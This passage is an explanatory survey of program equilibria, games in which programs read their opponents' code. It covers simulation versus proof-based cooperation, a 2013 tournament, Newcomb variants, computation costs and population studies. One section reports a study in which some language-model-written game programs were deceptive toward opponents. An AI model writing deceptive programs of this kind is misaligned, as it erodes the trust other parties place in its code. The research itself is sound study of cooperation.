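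CopyCheck's weakness is that even a comment added to one copy makes both programs defect. The same happens if one player writes "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that two communities could each write their own version of this program and end up defecting against each other.

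A looser comparison still requires some agreement. For example, a program could compare only the first 117 characters and ignore the rest, provided that those characters contain the whole test and the instruction to cooperate. Looking for a keyword is riskier. Filan describes a tournament in which many programs cooperated if the opponent's text contained a string that signalled cooperation. A DefectBot with that string in a comment would exploit all of those programs.

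### Running the opponent with a time limit

If a program runs its opponent, comments and spacing no longer matter. But two copies of CopyMove, which runs its opponent and returns the same move, never finish. Oesterheld notes in Filan's interview that CopyMove would work if the players submitted their programs in turn, because the second player would see it and submit a cooperator. When both players submit at once, an obvious remedy is a time limit:

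```
def TimedCopy(opponent_text):
    run opponent_text on my_text for at most 10 seconds
    if it returned a move: return that move
    return D
```

TimedCopy makes the same move as any fast opponent that doesn't randomise. When two copies play each other, both run out of time, because each simulates a program that is waiting for a 10-second simulation to end. Both then return the default, D. If we change the default to C, the copies cooperate, but an opponent can exploit TimedCopy by waiting 11 seconds and then defecting.

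DUPOC also defects by default, yet two copies of it cooperate when their budget is large enough. This is possible because a proof about a program, unlike a simulation, can skip steps of the program's run. The regress argument therefore holds for TimedCopy but not for DUPOC.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which many entries ran their opponents' code. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received its opponent's source code, had 10 seconds to return C or D, and played once against every other entry. A program that gave no answer got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Failing to halt was therefore always worse than defecting, and trapping an opponent in a loop earned no more than letting it defect.

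The tournament had 21 entries, according to the organiser's post *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. With 20 opponents and at most 3 points from each, the highest possible score was 60. Margaret Sy's winning program scored 39, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, with Sy's defecting 80% of the time.

Random programs are difficult to simulate because one run may return C and the next D. A program that ran Sy's entry once and copied its move would cooperate in 20% of matches. Sy's program would defect in 80% of those matches, so the copying program would be exploited in 16% of all matches.

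Luck also mattered, since each pair met only once. Three of the entries were identical CooperateBots, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times, which changed the order at the top. These are some of the results:

| Entry | What it did | First run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
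| selbram | Simulated the opponent and made extra checks, but defected in every match of the first run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected 50% of the time at random | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot (three entries) | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

Quinn's delay was a trap for simulators. A program that ran Quinn's entry twice against anything other than CooperateBot would exceed its 10 seconds and score 0 instead of 1. Quinn scored 1 either way, but lowering rivals' scores can help when the prize goes to the highest score. Several simulators had timers that let them stop and defect against slow opponents, the same default as TimedCopy's.

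The results are weak evidence about simulation as a method, because the tournament had few entries and programming errors affected some of the more ambitious ones. One crashed whenever the program it was simulating tried to run another program. Commenters also expected random programs to do badly in a second tournament, since opponents can easily recognise them from their code and defect.

### Stopping at random

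In the discussion before the tournament, a participant suggested ending the regress with a small chance of cooperating outright. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, analysed this idea. The program has the name ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a fixed probability above zero:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent_text):
    with probability ε: return C
    return run(opponent_text, my_text)
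```

When two copies play each other, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each program in this chain stops with probability ε. The chance that the chain has more than n levels is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It has 1/ε levels on average. If ε is 0.01, the average is 100 levels, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

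The last program in the chain returns C without running anything. Each program above it returns the C it gets from the program below, so two copies always cooperate, however long the chain is.

To find out whether this is an equilibrium, we need to know how well another program could do against GroundedFairBot. With our payoffs, a player gets 1 point, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. Suppose that the other program halts and cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability p. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the other program's average payoff is:

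1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

DefectBot always defects, so it has p = 0 and earns 1 + 2ε, while a program that always cooperates has p = 1 and earns 2. If ε is at most 1/2, raising p never lowers the payoff, so no program earns more than 2 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If ε is above 1/2, DefectBot earns more than 2. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of 2/3 for ε instead, because it uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator.

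GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. DUPOC never earns less than 1, but GroundedFairBot earns only 1 − ε against DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The end of the chain acts as the first round, and each level above it acts as a later one. Other repeated-game strategies that look only at the opponent's last move can be turned into programs the same way, and the programs are as exploitable as the strategies they come from. A strategy that punishes any past defection forever can't be converted this way, because it would have to look at more than one earlier round.

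### Three or more players

With three players, the natural extension would be for each program to run both opponents. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, so the tenth level has about 357 simulations on average, and the number keeps growing with each level.

Such a program may never finish. Let h be the probability that it halts. It stops at once with probability ε, and otherwise halts only if both of the simulations it starts halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². When ε is below 1/2, h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1.

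Simulating one other player is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 point to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2 points instead. Suppose each program simulates one of the other two players at random and copies the move it sees. A player who defects gains 1 point directly but loses 1 for each other player who defects in response. If ε is at most 1/3, the others respond often enough to make defection unprofitable.

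This method fails when the players have to punish one particular player. If Player 1 simulates Player 2 and sees a defection, Player 2 may have defected first, or may only be punishing Player 3 for an earlier defection. Player 1 then can't tell which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first one below ε, so each program treats the real game as the third round. It simulates the first round by running all the programs on the list starting at 0.04, where they act immediately. It simulates the second by running them on the list starting at 0.35, where they first simulate the round before. All the simulations stop at the same place, and each program has the whole history before it chooses its move.

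With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. The players can also use these numbers to coordinate their moves. If the programs repeat the same simulations, their average running time is infinite when ε is small. Storing each result makes the average finite, and it then grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε.

Filan worries that everyone has to agree on the list and how to use it. Oesterheld accepts that this is a drawback compared with the original program, though players who choose slightly different values of ε still halt.

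### Outcomes that simulation cannot sustain

If each program has only its own private list of random numbers, simulation is weaker than text comparison. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If some defect, the first two defectors take 14 each and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer is not enough to stop a defector.

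Suppose Pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, at random. The other two simulate Pirate 1 with their own random numbers, so they can't tell whether the real Pirate 1 will defect this time. Each sees a defection in simulation three quarters of the time. If each hires a lawyer whenever that happens, both hire one in only 9/16 of cases, and Pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average, which is better than 10. If the other two respond by defecting instead, Pirate 1 still earns about 10.66.

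Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate one another cannot keep all three pirates cooperating without shared random numbers. The proof excludes programs that deliberately run forever in response to an unwanted move. Programs that compare one another's text can keep the pirates cooperating without shared random numbers, because they can detect any change to Pirate 1's program before it makes a move.

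Even with two players, the design of the simulation matters. In one game, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. Sending it doubles it to $6, and the second player can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. If the second player's program returns $4 with probability p, the second player earns 6p − 4p² dollars on average. This is $2 when p is 1 but $2.25 when p is 3/4, so the second player earns more by sometimes keeping everything.

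If the first player's program runs the other program twice and requires $4 both times, the second player earns p²(6 − 4p), where p is the probability that their program returns $4. This is highest when p is 1, so the second player does best by always returning $4. Running the program twice is safe here because the second player can submit "return $4", which doesn't simulate anyone. Programs that use the same random stop on both sides can't sustain this outcome. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers.

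### Proof and simulation compared

The methods treat the following opponents differently. Each cell gives the move of the program at the top first, and DUPOC has a large budget:

| Opponent | CopyCheck | GroundedFairBot | DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| A copy with a short comment added | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| CooperateBot | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D with probability 1 − ε | D, D |
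| A fast cooperator with no short proof that it cooperates | D, C | C, C | D, C |
| A program that counts to 10^100, then cooperates | D, C | No answer in practice, except with probability ε | C, C |

GroundedFairBot depends only on what its opponent does, so rewriting the opponent without changing its behaviour can matter only by changing its running time. DUPOC also depends on whether the proof fits within its budget. Simulation is therefore more robust for messy but fast software, while proof is better for slow programs with a simple structure.

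The two approaches also need different amounts of computation. Filan finds it wasteful that two copies of GroundedFairBot pass control back and forth about 1/ε times, when a proof that two DUPOCs cooperate takes the same amount of computation whatever ε another program might choose. Oesterheld suggests a compiler that recognises such a chain and works out the result without running it. This would be a limited kind of proof search that helps only with patterns the compiler recognises. But DUPOC has to find its proof, and an alphabetical search would take far longer than a chain of 100 simulations.

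Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot and score 2 points when they could score 3. Oesterheld isn't sure this is a mistake. Suppose an opponent chooses at random from a list of programs. Program 0 is CooperateBot, and each later program cooperates with us only if we cooperate with the one before it. If we defect against program n, we gain 1 point when we meet it but lose 2 points when we meet program n + 1. If each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, defecting doesn't raise our expected score as long as ε is at most 1/2, the same limit as for GroundedFairBot.

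Filan replies that some people do submit simple programs, and the three CooperateBots of 2013 support this. But exploiting them safely is hard for a simulator. A second simulation could test whether the opponent would still cooperate if the simulator defected, but it could also bring back the explosion of simulations. We could add a special rule for opponents that never use their input, though Oesterheld considers such rules unsatisfying tricks.

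### Do provers cooperate with simulators?

CopyCheck defects against GroundedFairBot and DUPOC, because their texts differ from its own. But GroundedFairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proves this for DUPOC without a budget:

1. If S proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, then DUPOC cooperates. This follows from DUPOC's code.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then GroundedFairBot cooperates, because it either returns C outright or copies DUPOC's C.
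3. So if S proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

A proof in S can handle a random program by treating the random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, GroundedFairBot can cooperate outright when its first three bits are all 0. Step 2 then needs only two cases, one where those three bits are all 0 and one where they aren't.

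The bounded version of Löb's theorem extends the argument to DUPOC(k) for large k. This cooperation adds to the simulator's running time, though, because unless GroundedFairBot stops at once, it has to run DUPOC(k)'s entire proof search before it can copy the result.

CIMCIC searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Against GroundedFairBot, it finds one without Löb's theorem, by the argument in step 2 with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC. Critch and colleagues showed that the two provers, DUPOC and CIMCIC, also cooperate with each other.

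PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot slightly, so that it accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, the two programs cooperate when θ is 0.9. When θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and GroundedFairBot cooperates only 10% of the time. This result is for the unbounded PrudentBot, and the bounded version may also need failure certificates.

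With a suitable θ and a small enough ε, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. Players therefore don't have to agree in advance whether to use proof or simulation, which makes cooperation much less fragile than with CopyCheck.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, though a program can still run one. A language model can instead read an opponent's code and estimate what it will do.

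In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify strategies written as programs. They also had model-based agents write programs for repeated games, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive, so reading each other's code made cooperation possible but didn't ensure it.

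Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to write a program in response to the opponent's code. The model drafts a program, which plays against the opponent, and then revises it using the payoffs and the results of tests for programming errors. The opponent's code stays fixed during these revisions, which avoids the regress of two programs predicting each other at the same time.

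Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task in which players move around a grid. These are easier tests of trust than the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players mostly have the same goals. The results don't show how well the method would resist an opponent trying to exploit it.

A model's reading of a program is also a guess, so a program that relies on it loses DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation. The model may also be hard to inspect. Oesterheld suggests in Filan's interview that a player's program could be a prompt for a particular language model. The opponent could read the prompt but might not learn much from the model's weights.

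## How large a budget to choose

A player who submits DUPOC(k) or CUPOD(k) has to choose the budget k. In a program game, a larger budget can lower the player's payoff, because the opponent can read the budget and react to it. A larger budget can't worsen the answer when somebody solves a problem alone, because they can ignore whatever they don't need.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 point if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher gets 1 point if they differ. Suppose that each player submits a program that simulates the other with a time limit:

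```
def Match_t(opponent_text):
    run opponent_text on my_text for at most t steps
    if it returned a move: return that move
    return heads
```

```
def Mismatch_s(opponent_text):
    run opponent_text on my_text for at most s steps
    if it returned a move: return the opposite move
    return heads
```

Suppose Match's limit t is a million steps and Mismatch's limit s is a thousand. Mismatch runs out of time simulating Match, which is itself simulating Mismatch, so it returns its default, heads. Match has enough time to simulate all of this, and it returns heads too. If we swap the limits, Match runs out of time and returns heads, and Mismatch simulates this and returns tails. In both cases, the program with much more time wins. If the limits are equal, both programs run out of time and return heads, so Match wins only because the two defaults are the same.

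The two programs can't both predict correctly, and the halting argument with a clock favours the one with enough extra time.

The winner depends only on the relative size of the limits. If both players multiply their limits by a thousand, the same player wins, but both computers work a thousand times as long. No pair of limits is an equilibrium, because the loser could always win by choosing a much higher limit.

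A player who expects the opponent to have more time can submit a program that tosses a fair coin when it runs. If the opponent can't see the toss, each player wins half the time, however large the opponent's budget is.

*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) uses repeated matching pennies to study learning against an adversary, where one player tries to predict the other, who tries to stay unpredictable.

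### No program is optimal against every opponent

Economists have used similar arguments to ask whether a machine could be a perfectly rational player. Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) treats players as computing machines that know each other's code. If perfect rationality requires predicting every possible opponent, the halting argument shows that no machine can be perfectly rational.

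No program that always answers makes the best move against every opponent, and matching pennies gives a short proof. If the matcher submits any program that always answers, the mismatcher can submit one that, like Contrary_c, runs its opponent and does the opposite. The matcher then loses, although the other move would have won.

*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) assumes that Turing machines receive all the relevant information as input, including the opponent's program. It proves that no machine always makes the right move given its opponent's choice, even if all the opponents are also machines that optimise.

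Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, also assumes that each player uses an algorithm that the other knows, but finds that rational play is possible in more cases. An algorithm can act rationally on a natural subset of solvable games if its opponents are also rational, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational algorithms exist for many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

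Whether an optimal program exists can depend on how the rules treat a program that never returns a move. In the stag hunt, each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. Suppose the rules count a program that never returns a move as hunting hare. Then CopyMove, which runs its opponent and returns the same move, makes the best move against every opponent. If the opponent never returns a move, neither does CopyMove, and both count as hunting hare.

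Now suppose that returning no move counts as hunting stag for the first player and hunting hare for the second. The second player can submit a program that runs the first player's program, returns "stag" if the result is "hare", and loops forever if the result is "stag". Whatever the first player's program does, the two players' moves differ, so the first player would have done better with the other move.

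In all these results, "best" means the best reply to the move the opponent actually makes. DefectBot always makes the best reply in this sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it earns only 1 against DUPOC(k) with a large budget, while CooperateBot earns 2, because DUPOC's move depends on which program it faces.

We also can't always compute a best reply to a strategy that we know completely. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame) shows that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) proves that no algorithm can compute a Nash equilibrium for every finite game with computable payoffs, although each such game has an equilibrium in computable strategies.

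### Two DUPOCs and two CUPODs with different budgets

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a larger k lets DUPOC(k) prove that more opponents will cooperate, without risking exploitation, but it makes two CUPODs defect against each other instead of cooperating.

The budgets don't have to be equal. Let K be a budget large enough for the results about copies to hold:

| Budgets | Two DUPOCs | Two CUPODs |
|---|---|---|
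| 10 and 10 | D, D (1 each) | C, C (2 each) |
| 10 and K | D, D (1 each) | C, C (2 each) |
| K and K | C, C (2 each) | D, D (1 each) |

In the middle row, the program with a budget of 10 can't prove anything, so it uses its default. DUPOC(10) defects, and DUPOC(K) also defects because it can't prove that DUPOC(10) cooperates. CUPOD(10) cooperates, and CUPOD(K) also cooperates because it can't prove that CUPOD(10) defects.

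A player with CUPOD(K) who faces another CUPOD(K) can therefore raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by cutting their own budget to 10. However, the smaller budget does worse against DefectBot, which exploits CUPOD(10) but not CUPOD(K). When both players use DUPOC, choosing K is never worse than choosing 10, but it helps only if the other player also chooses a large budget.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

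Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* describes a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A superintelligent predictor puts two opaque boxes on a table, and you can take either the large box alone or both. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

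Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more than taking only the large one, whatever the large box contains. But people who take both leave with $1,000, and people who take only the large box leave with $1,000,000.

Gary Drescher proposed a version in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev presented it in a 2011 post, *Example decision theory problem*. The agent's extra power seems to cost it $999,000:

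1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the large box is full.
2. In either case, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can work out steps 1 and 2 from the agent's design. It therefore leaves the large box empty.

A program whose only instruction is to take the large box gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can determine what it will do.

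A later post, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, analyses two formal cases. In both, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and leaves the large box empty if it finds none. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or both boxes if it finds none. The cases differ in who searches in Peano Arithmetic and who searches in ZFC, a much stronger system based on set theory:

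| | Predictor's search | Agent's search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, up to length N | Large box only, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC, up to length N | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | Both boxes, $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound and that Peano Arithmetic can prove which action the agent takes, since the agent's search is finite. The agent therefore has a short proof that it takes only the large box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. So it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. It takes only the large box, which the predictor has filled.

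When we swap the systems, the agent can prove what is in the large box by following the predictor's finite search. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both boxes either way. The predictor can quickly prove in ZFC that the agent will take both, so it leaves the large box empty.

In this model, the agent that does badly has unlimited search but weaker axioms. A commenter on the post notes that the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds the agent's reasoning worrying. The agent proves that taking only the large box would yield $0, and doesn't prove that it would yield $1,000,000. The $0 is correct because the box is empty, but it is empty only because the agent takes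 both boxes.

In a post listed in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, Chris Leong asks whether the problem is fair. In the ordinary version, only the agent's choice matters because the predictor is accurate. Here the agent's internal design matters too, because a weak predictor can read only some designs. The objection is reasonable for grading ways of making decisions, but it doesn't help a player whose opponents have limited budgets.

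Abram Demski proposes a remedy in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent thinks for a short time and then chooses a policy, which is a rule for using whatever it learns later. At that point it doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy, and it chooses to take one box. It can then use its full computing power without reopening that choice. Demski concedes that this doesn't give the insight a real solution would. The agent also has to choose late enough to understand the problem but before it knows the prediction.

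We can see how much depends on the agent's rule by simplifying the predictor. Suppose that it fills the large box only if it finds a proof of at most N symbols that the agent will take that box alone. This predictor is DUPOC with different labels for the moves. For large N, five agents do as follows:

| Agent | Large box | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the large box | Full | Large box | $1,000,000 |
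| Always takes both | Empty | Both | $1,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then takes whatever pays more | Empty | Both | $1,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then does the opposite of what would match the box | Empty | Large box | $0 |
| Simulates the predictor, then takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty | Full | Large box | $1,000,000 |

The agent in the fourth row takes both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty. It has enough computing power to defeat the predictor, but it ends up with an empty box. The agent in the last row has the same computing power and gets the million. If there is a short enough proof that this agent takes one box, the predictor fills the large box, and the agent then takes only that box. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large N. Simulating the predictor is therefore harmless if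 the agent responds to the result in a way that the predictor can reward.

### When computation has a price

In all these examples, running time does not affect payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) instead reduces a player's payoff with each step their program takes. Every program receives both programs' texts and may run for any length of time. If a player's program takes t steps, the player receives δ^t times the payoff in the table, where δ is a number slightly below 1. A player whose program never returns a legal move gets 0. If only the opponent's program fails to return one, the player gets the highest payoff that their own move could have earned, also multiplied by δ^t.

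Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12. With that value, a billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63%. A search through 10^20 texts, which DUPOC(10) might need, would reduce any payoff to almost nothing.

The main result is another folk theorem, for games without negative payoffs. It says that programs can sustain a wide range of agreements at almost no cost when δ is close enough to 1. Each player has to get at least what they could secure against an opponent who sees their move and picks the most damaging reply, and the game has to offer each player some chance of more. The agreement may also link the two players' moves. Fortnow's programs work like this:

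1. Each player inserts a random string into the agreed program and submits it.
2. If the opponent's text is the agreed program with some string in it, the program combines the two strings and uses the result to look up a pair of moves. The result is random as long as either string is, so neither player can steer it.
3. If the opponent's text is anything else, the program simulates the opponent and makes the most damaging reply.

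A player who submits a different program gets 0 if that program never answers, and a low payoff if it does. The simulation could take a very long time, but it never runs if both players keep to the agreement.

Discounting payoffs for computation time also gives an equilibrium to some games that otherwise have none. In one of Fortnow's examples, each player names a whole number. The larger number wins $100, and the players split the money if they tie. This game has no Nash equilibrium because a player can always name a larger number, just as they can choose a longer time limit in matching pennies. Fortnow's program names 1 if the opponent has submitted the same program. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and names the next number above the opponent's. If both players submit this program, each gets almost $50, and a player who submits something else gets $0.

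These programs deter free riders by checking the opponent's text, but DUPOC does not deter them. If searching reduces a player's payoff at all, two DUPOCs are no longer an equilibrium, because either player could switch to CooperateBot, which skips the search and still gets cooperation from DUPOC(k). The other player would then do best with DefectBot.

Discounting payoffs for computation time can also change what it means to play well. Fortnow imagines chess with 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, the discount makes it worth less than resigning at once. A player does better by searching a few moves ahead and stopping when the discount for further search would outweigh the likely gain.

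Halpern and Pass restate their more general framework in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2019). Each player chooses a Turing machine, which takes the player's private information as input, and the machine's computation affects the player's utility. This effect doesn't have to follow Fortnow's formula.

With other penalties, an equilibrium can disappear. Suppose each player in matching pennies has to choose a single program, and a program that tosses a coin carries a slightly larger penalty than one that always returns heads. Against a player who tosses a coin, always returning heads wins as often as tossing one and carries a smaller penalty, so no player would toss a coin in reply. But if neither player tosses a coin, the loser can win by switching to the other side of the coin, so no pair of these programs is an equilibrium.

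### Eight programs in a population

Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs succeed when players can choose from a fixed list of eight. Their payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, −1 for cooperating with a defector, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. All the programs that search for proofs have the same large budget, and the programs pay nothing for computation. The list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate:

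| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Makes the move that its opponent makes against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Makes the opposite of the move that its opponent makes against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |

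Players may choose a program at random. Duclaux and colleagues calculated every equilibrium of this game and found three separate groups:

| Group | What players choose | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 3/2 |
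| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. This bound comes from two threats, DefectBot and OBot. Let x be the probability of CooperateBot and y the probability of TitForTatBot, with DUPOC making up the rest. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it averages 3x, which must not exceed 2. This means x is at most 2/3. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DUPOC, so 2x + 3y must not exceed 2. The largest possible x + y is therefore 8/9, with x = 2/3 and y = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DUPOC.

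Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations from this list, and all of them reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, with a final share of at least 15%. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it.

Every population still became fully cooperative when CUPOD was removed from the list. When two "troll" programs were added, only 97.5% of populations did. One of the trolls defects only against DUPOC, so DefectBot earns 3 against that troll while DUPOC earns 0. When DUPOC is rare, this can hold back its growth for a very long time. With two more provers on the list, including CIMCIC, every population became fully cooperative again. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs, but the troll doesn't defect against it.

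With the original eight programs, the share falls to 95.9% if failure certificates fit within the budget. There are then two more partly cooperative equilibria, though no simulated population converged to either.

They then limited the information each program gets about its opponent. Transparency ranges from 0, where a program gets no information about which of the eight it faces, to 1, where it can identify its opponent with certainty. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. With a required probability of 80%, and signals based on how programs behave, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48. When the required probability was 100%, only full transparency produced cooperation.

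Studying a list of eight programs can show that cooperation can spread without anyone arranging it, and which of those programs keep defectors out, but not that the result would hold if another program were added. Duclaux and colleagues say their equilibrium claims are relative to the list they chose, and their simulations don't let new programs appear.

For example, everyone earns 2 in the equilibrium with 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC. This equilibrium fails if we add a program that defects when its opponent's text is exactly CooperateBot's and cooperates otherwise. When k is large, DUPOC can easily prove that this program cooperates with it. The new program therefore earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against DUPOC, an average of about 2.67. It would have no advantage in a population consisting only of DUPOC, because no program can earn more than 2 against DUPOC.

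The simulations also don't show how large a budget to choose, because every prover has the same k and loses no points by using it. If each search reduced a prover's score by even 0.01 points, CooperateBot would score higher than DUPOC in a fully cooperative population. CooperateBot's share would grow until it passed about two thirds, and DefectBot could then start to spread.
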